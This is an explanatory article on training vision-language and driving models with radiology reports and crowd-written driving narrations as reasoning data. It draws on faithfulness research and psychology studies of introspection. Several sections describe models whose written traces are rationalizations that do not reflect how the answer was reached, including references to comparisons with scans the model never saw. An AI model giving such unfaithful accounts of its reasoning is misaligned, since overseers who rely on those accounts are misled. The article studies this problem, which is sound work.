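# Training AI models on reports and narrations as if they were reasoning

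## Why reports and narrations are used as reasoning data

Many AI models write out reasoning before they answer a question or steer a car, and developers teach them to do this with examples. In some fields, developers make the examples from documents that people wrote for another purpose, such as a radiologist's report on a scan or a viewer's note on what a driver did and why. Often a language model rearranges the document into steps that end in an answer, and the developers then train a new model to write similar text. They have done this with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, and with driving vision-language-action models (driving VLAs), which take camera images and produce text and a planned path for the car. It is an open question whether a model trained this way uses the text to reach its answer or reaches the answer independently of it.

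### One report and one narration

*Eyes on the Image* (2025), a paper on models that write chest X-ray reports, reprints a short report in full. The patient, a woman with cirrhosis, alcoholic hepatitis and a recent pneumonia, had run a fever, and her doctors wanted to know whether the X-ray showed pneumonia. Under "Findings", the radiologist noted a feeding tube that ran past the lower edge of the image, lungs "clear without consolidation, effusion or edema" (no solid patches and no excess fluid), a normal outline of the heart and central chest, and no acute bone abnormality. Under "Impression", the section for conclusions, the radiologist wrote "Enteric tube in place. No focal consolidation."

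The radiology report contains a conclusion and grounds for it, although the main ground (no consolidation) nearly restates the conclusion. It doesn't record where the radiologist looked first, whether a faint shadow needed a second look, or whether the history of fever changed how hard they searched. The reader also has to take the last step, from "no consolidation" to an answer about pneumonia. The cleaned version of the report, printed beside the original, keeps the findings and the impression but drops the doctors' question.

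The driving example comes from *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), which presents a collection of narrated dashcam videos called BDD-X. One entry reads "The car is moving into the left lane", with the reason "because the school bus in front of it is stopping." Crowd workers who knew US driving rules wrote these entries. They watched clips of about 40 seconds, which they could pause and rewind, and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They typed what the driver did in one box and why in another. The bus is a sensible reason, but the driver may have wanted the left lane anyway, for a turn two streets on, and the worker could not have known. Kim and colleagues call their reference explanations "often rationalizations" because an observer produced them.

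Both texts are post-hoc records, written after a decision or by an onlooker, that state the conclusion and some of the grounds for it. A think-aloud record is speech that researchers capture while a person is still doing the task, before the person has settled on a conclusion.

### What developers train on them

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a model writes before its answer or action and presents as the steps that lead there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algebra example in which 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The model writes that it needs 24% of 30%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and picks that option.

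Developers have several ways to train a model to write such text. In imitation training (the field's usual name is supervised fine-tuning) they show it finished examples and adjust it to give each successive word a high probability. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, an X-ray model that learned from hospital reports, write the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid X, Q, y_{<t}),$$

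where $X$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $y$ the trace and the answer joined into one string of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model assigns. For example, the model sees an X-ray and the question whether the heart is enlarged, and training pushes it towards a stored paragraph about heart size that ends in "A) Yes". Every token carries the same weight in this sum. The answer is one or two tokens at the end of a paragraph.

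An outcome reward is a reinforcement-learning signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model picks an option and gets 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if not, whatever it wrote beforehand. Process supervision also scores or supplies the intermediate steps. Fan and colleagues compute one such score as the share of a trace's observations that agree with the radiologist's report, so a trace with four observations, three of them in the report, scores 0.75. This score does not measure whether the model used the observations to choose its answer.

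### Why the records are attractive

One reason is that reports and narrations are plentiful. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2019) provides the reports and images of 65,379 patients seen at a Boston emergency department. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck et al., 2024) covers another 64,725 patients and has 36 million tokens of text. Radiologists wrote these reports as part of their job, and the hospitals had already paid for the work.

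Recorded reasoning is much scarcer. Fan and colleagues say that medical models that reason are hard to develop partly because reliable reasoning data is scarce and expensive. For driving, *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes a dataset of live spoken commentary by drivers in London, from a project called SAX. It is 9.5 hours long, while BDD-X is 77. Radiology now has a large exception, *CheXthought* (2026), for which Sharma, Long and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists reasoning aloud. Each recording took 6.9 minutes on average, or roughly 12,000 hours of doctors' time in total.

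| Collection | Who produced the text, and when | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists, in routine care | 227,835 reports on 377,110 images |
| CheXpert Plus | Radiologists, in routine care | 187,711 reports on 223,228 images |
| BDD-X | Viewers of the video, after the drive | More than 26,000 described actions in 6,984 videos |
| SAX | Drivers, while driving | 491 driving sequences |
| CheXthought | Radiologists, while reading the image for the project | 103,592 spoken traces on 50,312 images |

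The headline counts somewhat overstate the supply. Developers who want intermediate steps look for them mainly in the findings section, and Chambon and colleagues identified a separate findings section in only 47,328 of their reports, about a quarter. Nearly all the reports have an impression, so most of the collection has a labeled conclusion but no separate section for the observations behind it.

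### Do reports document reasoning?

The people who build these datasets disagree about what a report is. Fan and colleagues hold that radiologists analyse an image step by step and that these workflows are "meticulously documented in clinical reports", which move from findings to impressions as clinical standards require. On this view hospitals have been storing process supervision for years, and earlier developers, who relied on outcome rewards, neglected it. Sharma and colleagues hold that developers have been training on labels and reports, "neither of which characterizes the underlying expert reasoning process". What they miss in a report is the search across the image, the return to a doubtful region and the weighing of one diagnosis against another. They regard the formal report as a compressed output of all that. (Each group released a dataset that suits its own claim.)

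Part of the disagreement is over the word "reasoning". Fan and colleagues mean a relation between evidence and diagnosis that a reader can follow and check. Sharma and colleagues mean the process by which a particular person looked at the evidence, weighed it and reached the diagnosis. The report on the feverish patient contains a little of the first kind of reasoning and none of the second. Johnson and colleagues say that voice-recognition software transcribed the MIMIC-CXR reports while the radiologists were reading the images, which gives Fan and colleagues some support because the reports were not written wholly afterwards. Still, reports conventionally put findings before the impression, so the order on the page is poor evidence of the order in which anyone thought.

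Neither claim establishes whether a trained model will use the reasoning it writes to reach its answer. A model could learn to use a textbook argument that no radiologist ever thought through, or to recite a genuine transcript of expert thought while reaching its answer another way.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction that most later work uses, between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example close to the present subject, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains a model's decisions. They argue that plausibility dominates in such a system and that nothing guarantees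 faithfulness. An explanation written to fit an answer that was reached in some other way is a rationalization.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This applies to doctors' grades too. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

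In radiology, truth is a third property to keep separate from these two. Radiologists reviewed the chains that Fan and colleagues had mined from reports and gave them average scores between 7.25 and 7.97 on a scale from −10 to 10. This is fair evidence that the chains describe the images well. But a model can write a true and convincing description of an X-ray and still have based its diagnosis on something else, such as the overall look of the image.

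Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails. They ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and which inputs. Six years on, there is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

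### Three possible results of training

A model that has learned to write traces from records may depend on the content of those traces. Lanham and colleagues illustrate this with the television problem. When they changed 24% to 20% in the model's own trace and let it continue, the error led the model to calculate 6%. It found no such option and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Alternatively, the trace may help regardless of its meaning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens allow more computation before the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy, but larger models have since shown gains. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler, such as dots or counting, between question and answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54%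 to 72% on sums that need one recalled fact (the age at which Mozart died, plus 93) and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They also copied the model's internal state at the dots from one sum into another. The first sum's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second, so the model was doing relevant computation at those positions.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained small models from scratch on traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied, and these models did about as well as models trained on correct traces. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a reason to expect a gap between how a model uses tokens and what they mean in English. When training rewards only the final answer, the tokens only have to help produce that answer, whatever they appear to say. Imitation training instead makes the tokens resemble the records, without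 requiring them to help produce the answer.

The remaining possibility is that the trace only accompanies an answer the model reached another way. Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace does not cause the answer just because it comes first. One of the chains that Fan and colleagues print shows how training on a record can teach a model to produce such traces. The correct option lists an enlarged central chest, an enlarged heart, lung opacity, edema and support devices. The mined steps rule out the first four and confirm a device, yet conclude that this option is the answer. The answer does not follow from those steps, so a model that imitates such a text has to find the answer another way. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) notes that a driving model can score well on both its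 text and its path while the two have little to do with each other.

All three kinds of model may produce identical text and answers, so reading their output cannot distinguish them. An intervention test can distinguish them by changing the trace, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. Manalu and colleagues make a set of such edits to the traces of driving models. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a similar test that compares a model's direct answer with its answers when given its own trace, a correct trace, a slightly corrupted trace, and an irrelevant trace of equal length.

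| Edit to the trace | If the answer depends on the content | If the trace helps by being there | If the trace only accompanies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Answers get worse | Answers get worse | No change |
| Replace it with dots of equal length | Answers get worse | No change | No change |
| Reverse a key step or decision | The answer follows the edit | No change | No change |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | No change | No change | No change |

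Tests on real models are harder to interpret. Rewording a trace should have no effect, but a model may react to any unfamiliar wording, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of an edit that changes the meaning. Deletion has the same weakness, because a model that has always written a trace may do worse without one only because the situation is new. The effect of length is also hard to isolate. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), which argues that content matters and length does not, points out that prompting for longer reasoning changes what the model writes as well as how much. One model can also fall under different columns for different tasks, depending on whether it could have answered without the trace.

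Editing the trace also doesn't test whether the trace matches the image. A driving model's planned path might follow exactly from its text even if the text describes a pedestrian who isn't there. To check for this, experimenters erase a pedestrian from the camera frames, rerun the model, and see whether the stated reason and the planned path both change.

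## What the records contain and leave out

Radiologists write reports for the doctors who ordered the scan, and crowd workers write driving narrations for whoever set the task. Neither group has much reason to write down every step of its thinking, and each follows conventions about which steps to include.

### The parts of a radiology report

A full chest X-ray report has an indication, a comparison, findings and an impression, the four sections that *Attention based automated radiology report generation using CNN and LSTM* lists for a public collection from Indiana University. The indication gives the patient's history and the referring doctor's question. The comparison lists any earlier scans the radiologist consulted. *RTEX*, which presents a system for captioning X-rays, notes that some MIMIC-CXR reports also have sections such as "history" or "technique", but not consistently. Both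 systems learned from the findings section, which leaves out the doctor's question and the radiologist's conclusion.

Doctors read some of these sections more than others. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French doctors about CT and MRI reports. About 81% said they always read the conclusion, 37.5% the findings and 20.8% the indication, and 55.7% said they copy the conclusion word for word into the patient's record. (Only 7.4% of the doctors they approached replied, and most of those were under 35.) In a smaller survey, *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 39.0% of 59 clinicians said they read mainly the impression. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, tells radiologists that the conclusion is the only section busy doctors are sure to read, and that it should explain what the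 findings mean together instead of repeating them. Such a conclusion gives the reader the result of weighing the findings, which the radiologist did before writing it.

The indication, meaning the patient's history or the doctors' question, can also shape the conclusion. Sharma and colleagues compared radiologists who mentioned it with others who read the same image and did not. Those who mentioned it agreed with the original report more often, but only by 1.38 percentage points on average. When the comparison was not limited to readings of the same image, the difference for a collapsed lung was 16 points. Sharma and colleagues point out that the indication often names or strongly implies this diagnosis, for instance when a patient is breathless after a procedure. A model that gets only the image has to learn to state such a conclusion without one of the grounds the radiologist had.

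### Findings that radiologists don't mention

McCoubrie advises radiologists to drop "terms of perception", such as "is noted" or "there is", and to list normal structures tersely or name only the absent signs that bear on the referring doctor's question. Doctors trust long reports less, but brevity makes omissions ambiguous. McCoubrie cites a survey in which half of the referring doctors believed that a radiologist who didn't mention a feature might not have looked at it. The radiologist might also have looked and found it normal, or seen something abnormal that didn't matter for that patient.

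In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how much radiology reports differ from the images they describe. For 500 chest X-ray studies, five radiologists looked at the images and voted on 14 conditions, while another radiologist labeled the same conditions from the report's impression section alone. Over the eight most common conditions, agreement between the two sets of labels averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, depending on how "uncertain" labels were counted. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and the label from the report was negative in 101 of them.

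A radiologist then reviewed the disagreements to explain them. One intensive-care report left out an enlarged heart because it had no bearing on the patient's care there. Another report described an enlarged heart under findings but omitted it from the impression. In a third case, the report's author missed fluid around the lungs. The labeling instructions explain some of the gap. The radiologist who read the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report of fluid in the lungs counted as negative for the broader "lung opacity". That rule doesn't explain the disagreements over enlarged hearts, because an enlarged heart is already the specific condition.

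The mismatches are regular enough for a model to learn. Jain and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a report's text, what a radiologist would see in the image. Its labels matched the panel's more closely than did the labels of radiologists who had read the reports. A developer who assumes that anything a report omits was normal, and so writes "the heart is of normal size" into a trace, will often teach the model something false.

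### Comparisons with scans the model cannot see

Radiologists usually read a scan next to the patient's previous ones, so their reports often make comparisons. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) found that 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports contain at least one of 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" or "prior". The share that make a comparison is somewhat lower, because the keywords also match phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describes damaged lungs.

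A model that receives a single image cannot compare it with an earlier one, but it can still learn the wording of comparisons. In the samples that Ramesh and colleagues print, one model wrote that the heart "remains mildly enlarged" and another that the outlines of the heart and central chest "are stable". Neither had an earlier image. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of the reports its model generated referred to earlier studies. When the developers deleted such sentences from the training reports and trained again, the rate fell by 99.8% and a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. They used the same keyword matcher to delete the sentences and to measure the rate, which partly explains the near-total fall. The fall is still large enough to show that the model learned to make these references from the training reports.

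Ramesh and colleagues deleted words instead of sentences. They edited 103 reports by hand, trained a small model on them to mark each word as "keep" or "remove", and ran it over the whole collection. The number of keywords fell from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a system that outputs the stored text closest to the image. Its best score for similarity of meaning rose only from 0.2292 to 0.2351 when measured against reports from which medical annotators had removed comparisons.

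This kind of cleaning can't restore the information that a comparison stood for. It removed "are unchanged" from one sentence about the outlines of the heart and lung roots, leaving a phrase without a verb. "Heart size is stable" is even harder to rewrite, because the rewriter has to state the heart's actual size, which the sentence doesn't give.

Earlier scans affect a report's conclusion as well as its wording. In one of Jain and colleagues' cases, the report's author had seen more fluid in the lungs on a previous image and wrote "decreased pulmonary edema". The panel had only the current image and saw no edema.

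A radiologist may call a shadow harmless because it is "unchanged since last year." A model that writes the same words after seeing only one image can't have made that comparison, so it must have reached its conclusion some other way. In this case, we can tell that the stated reason is a rationalization without testing the model.

### Hedges and templates

McCoubrie distinguishes honest statements of doubt from hedging, by which he means evasive wording that lets the radiologist avoid committing to a view. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) lists typical phrases, such as "no evidence of", "borderline" and "no gross", and acknowledges that almost all radiologists sometimes avoid committing themselves. Doctors also disagree about how much certainty such phrases express. *Communication in radiology* cites a study in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly when they ranked 15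 expressions of probability from most to least certain.

Some radiologists hedge to protect themselves from lawsuits, although McCoubrie cites evidence that this doesn't work. "Cannot exclude pneumonia" may therefore reflect doubt about the image or fear of being sued, and the words a model is trained to imitate are the same either way. Hedges do carry some information about the scan. Sharma and colleagues recorded radiologists who hedged in 84.1% of their traces on poor-quality images and 44.2% on good ones, though these radiologists were working for a research project and weren't responsible for a patient's care.

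A radiologist who fills in a structured report template may leave in a ready-made statement that is wrong for the patient. McCoubrie lists this among the known drawbacks of the format. If a developer turns such a report into a chain of thought, the model is trained on an observation that nobody made.

### Radiologists recorded while reading

CheXthought is an attempt to capture what these conventions remove. Radiologists opened each X-ray in a web browser and spoke their reasoning as fully as they could while dragging the cursor over the region they were considering. Software transcribed their speech. Of the 501 readers, 222 were attending or staff radiologists and the rest were residents or fellows. The median trace is 117 words long and took 5.3 minutes.

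Unlike reports, the cursor tracks record the order in which readers searched the image. Readers mostly began near the upper center of the chest and reached the edges of the lungs late. About a third of the tracks covered most of the image and another third stayed in a narrow central area. Readers who searched broadly agreed with the original report more often (78.2%) than those who searched narrowly (68.3%). However, readers move a cursor deliberately, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the eye's fast, often unconscious movements.

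The traces are think-aloud records, with some qualifications. Readers followed a set framework that covered image quality and search pattern, then tubes and devices, observations, sources of uncertainty, final findings, comparison with earlier scans, and recommended follow-up. They edited their transcripts before submitting them. The transcripts contain only 22 words a minute, far fewer than ordinary speech, so readers either worked mostly in silence or cut a good deal afterwards. About two minutes into each case, the original radiology report became available in a side panel. At least three-quarters of the readings lasted longer than that, so in most cases the reader could check the report's conclusion before finishing.

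In CheXthought, 84.1% of the traces refer to change or stability over time, though about 40% of the imaging studies have no earlier study of the same patient in the collection. For those studies, some readers may have said only that they had nothing to compare with, and others may have taken the comparison from the side panel.

Sharma and colleagues checked how often a reader named a finding listed in the original report. The table shows some of these rates alongside the readers' agreement with one another.

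| Finding in the original report | Traces that name it | Agreement among readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 82.5% | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 74.1% | 0.89 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 64.5% | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 55.4% | 0.92 |
| Pneumonia | 37.4% | 0.30 |
| Lung lesion, such as a nodule or mass | 30.0% | 0.60 |

The missing 70% for lung lesions are lesions that the report lists and the trace doesn't. Different people wrote the two texts, so the reader behind the trace may have seen the lesion and left it out, missed it, or disagreed that it was one. Disagreement seems to explain the gap for pneumonia, since the readers barely agreed among themselves. They agreed almost unanimously about collapsed lung, with a kappa of 0.92, yet they often failed to name a collapse that the report lists, perhaps because the report's author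 knew of it from an earlier scan. But Sharma and colleagues put the readers' disagreement about collapsed lungs at 37.6% on 300 held-out images, which is hard to reconcile with that kappa.

Jain and colleagues' comparison is the better evidence on omission because it starts from what a panel saw in the image. There is no similar count of the reasoning that reports leave out. The recordings show that radiologists can say much more than they write, but nobody recorded the radiologists who wrote the original reports as they read the images.

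### Onlookers' accounts of driving

The crowd workers who wrote the BDD-X narrations were further from the decisions they explained than any radiologist. Kim and colleagues had them search each dashcam video for actions that were "interesting and justifiable" and mark when each began and ended, so actions without a visible reason were less likely to be included. Because the workers could rewind, they often explained a maneuver knowing what happened next, which the driver could not have known. In one entry, a car slows to a stop beside a line of parked cars, and the worker explains that there was nowhere to park and that another car ahead had double-parked. The worker was guessing, plausibly, that the driver wanted to park.

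Kim and colleagues defend the narrations as an account of typical causes. They argue that a right-turn sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking. To test whether workers agree, they had two workers annotate the same videos and picked out 165 intervals where both had described the action in identical words. The two workers' reasons scored 200.72 on CIDEr, a measure of shared phrasing that gives rarer phrases more weight. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.72. Someone who knew only that the car had slowed down, without seeing the road, could therefore score about two-thirds as high as a second worker. A model trained on these texts can likewise choose the action first, by whatever means, and then attach the reason that usually goes with it.

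The repetitive wording of the explanations makes this easier. Their most common words are "traffic", "light" and "red". Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *X-Blocks* that the explanations reuse a limited set of grammatical patterns.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short traffic scenes. The participants referred to mental states as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver. Another 382 people judged the explanations and tended to rate one higher the more it seemed to them to cite a purpose. An onlooker's explanation, such as "because it wants to turn," can therefore appeal to readers while being poor evidence that the onlooker knew why the car acted as it did.

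### Drivers who comment as they drive

Little of the London drivers' live commentary in SAX remains in the training text, although live commentary should bring the text closer to the decision. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* describes how annotators used the commentary and their own judgment to label the other road users in each scene and mark how much each had influenced the driver. Software then turned the labels into standard sentences such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane" ("ego" is the car with the camera). These sentences have a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 for the explanations in BDD-X. Most of the 491 sequences last about three seconds, so the explained driving totals roughly 25 minutes out of 9.5 hours.

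The driver's remarks only help in choosing the cause. This is useful because a pedestrian the driver mentioned is a better candidate than one a viewer happened to notice. But the records leave out any doubt, change of mind or second consideration the driver voiced. The same model scored 41.11 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for explanations learned from SAX and 0.33 for those learned from BDD-X. The paper suggests that more realistic explanations may have helped, but sentences built from 34 words are also far easier to match, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

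### The same complaint about scientific papers

The biologist Peter Medawar raised a similar problem in a 1963 radio talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?". He was criticizing the standard layout of papers, not accusing scientists of making up results. He argued that presenting the results first and their meaning afterwards makes it look as if scientists collect facts without expectations and then see what follows, when in practice an expectation decides which facts they look for. A radiology report also puts the findings before the impression, but it begins with the indication, which gives the suspicion that prompted the scan, unless a developer has removed it.

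## What people can report about how they decided

Even a radiologist who ignored the conventions of report-writing and tried to record exactly how they reached a diagnosis might get it wrong, because people don't observe all of their own thinking. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much of it people do observe. In many of their experiments, the experimenter influences someone's choice, or secretly replaces what they chose, and then asks them to explain the choice.

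### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passersby four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked outright whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. (The researchers had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. That failed, and they came across the position effect by accident.)

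Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. When asked how they got the idea, most said something like it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the cord Maier had set swinging. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

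Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they made a choice judge what would plausibly have caused it, rather than recalling their thinking. An outsider could make the same judgment. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had seen no file said how such details would influence them. The experimenters could measure each detail's true effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had been given it with the ratings of those who had not.

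| What the readers judged | Correlation of readers' explanations with the true effects | Correlation of readers' explanations with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Each correlation is based on only five details, so one odd result could change it a lot. But readers and observers agreed closely on all four judgments, including the three where the readers were wrong. Both the readers and the observers (0.98) were right about intelligence, because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

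By that standard, the drivers in BDD-X might not have explained their own maneuvers much better than the viewers did. The drivers would at least have known where they were going, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know private facts such as their plans. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their claim covers questions asked seconds or minutes after a choice, and they leave open what people could report if interrupted while choosing.

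### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, so it can't establish that any particular shopper gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who did. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Some people had two seconds to choose, some five and some as long as they liked.

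People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of the 354 switched trials (13%). Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. People missed switches between dissimilar faces as often as switches between similar ones. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

Raters then compared the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched faces, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in confidence, detail or emotional engagement, and the two sets were similar in length. Some people cited a feature that only the switched face had, which couldn't have been why they chose the original face. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. They remembered their choice correctly but didn't notice that the picture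 contradicted it.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this work as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's. The work shows that people can invent a reason and believe it, but not that they invent the reasons for choices they really made, although Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility. They also have no doubt that most people would have caught the switches if told to look for them. The choice mattered very little, but indifference probably doesn't fully explain why people missed the switches. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which many people still missed the switch when experimenters took attention and engagement into account.

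The raters' result is the most awkward one for anyone collecting explanations. If people state invented reasons as confidently and in as much detail as real ones, a developer can't tell which are real by reading them.

### Replies to the sceptics

Some critics argue that the interviewers asked the shoppers the wrong question. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that the shoppers may not have acted on the stockings' position. A shopper who works from left to right, compares each pair with the previous one and slightly favors the later one will usually choose the right-most pair without ever considering position. Newell and Shanks hold that in a fair test, interviewers must promptly ask about information that bears directly on the decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection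 misunderstand what introspection could be expected to reveal.

This is a good objection to the claim that people know nothing about their choices, because a shopper who said that the last pair felt finer may have been reporting a real impression. But the shopper didn't know that the order of inspection had produced that impression, and someone predicting the next shopper's choice would need to know the order, rather than how fine each pair felt.

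*A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the face experiment and added a trained interviewer who helped people describe how they had made some of their choices. People detected 80% of the switches when they had this help. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with guidance. The result shows that people retain more than they volunteer. But a person can detect a switch by remembering which face they picked, without knowing why they picked it, and the questioning may just have made people more watchful. Radiologists and dashcam viewers also don't get this kind of interview before they write.

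### Speaking during the task

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) offer a theory of which reports to trust. They assume that people hold the few things they are attending to in short-term memory, and can report only what is there or what they later retrieve from long-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may at some point have "315", the product of 45 and 7, in short-term memory, and can report it. But they can't report how they knew that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer arrives without intermediate steps to attend to.

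Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech by how much work the speaker has to do:

- Level 1 is saying aloud what is already in words, such as the "315".
- Level 2 is putting something else into words, such as an image or the position of a puzzle piece. It may slow the task down but should leave its course unchanged.
- Level 3 requires further thinking, for instance to pick out one kind of information or to give reasons. It can change how the person does the task.

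Ordinary thinking aloud belongs to the first two levels. Ericsson and Simon place commentary driving, in which drivers report every hazard they perceive, at Level 3, because the driver has to check whether each thing they notice counts as a hazard. The instruction to report hazards therefore partly determines what the driver thinks about.

The theory explains many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected. In one study, the experimenter told people that they had put up with stronger electric shocks than most and asked them why. The question invited a guess, since they had never compared themselves with others during the task. In other studies, experimenters asked their questions too late, or asked what people would have done in a different experiment. Ericsson and Simon also found a neglected detail in Maier's study, which was that the people who forgot the swinging cord described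 the solution as arriving in one step, whereas everyone who described several steps mentioned the cord.

When experimenters ask people for specific thoughts during a task, the answers match what people do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where their stated rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They stated the rule before placing the card, so they couldn't have made it up to explain the placement. This is strong evidence about simple sorting rules but weaker evidence about diagnosis, where people weigh several competing considerations and few of these take the form of a rule.

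Thinking aloud can also show that people reached the same answer in different ways. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) recorded 201 people thinking aloud during a test whose questions each suggest a tempting wrong answer. Psychologists usually assume that anyone who answers correctly has stopped to reflect. The recordings showed that most people who answered correctly had reflected, but some had not.

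Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are exactly the contents of short-term memory, and they agree that people with no memory to draw on will theorize instead. They also concede that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed contain little evidence of what people were attending to at the time.

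### Whether speaking changes the thinking

A think-aloud record would be a poor guide to silent thought if speaking changed how people think. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarizes a meta-analysis of 94 studies that tested for this effect (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011). People who only voiced their current thoughts did about as well as people who worked silently, but those who also had to explain their thoughts did better than the silent group.

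Earlier experiments that Ericsson and Simon describe show the same contrast. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups were equally accurate, but the talkers took about 50% longer. In another, people moved disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions than the others and later did better on a harder version.

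One exception to the average is a study, reported by Double and Birney, in which older adults gained about 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, by thinking aloud. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud did not affect performance on the other tasks in the study. Nobody has explained the result, but it raises the concern that thinking aloud could also change how well people read X-rays, which is a similar visual task.

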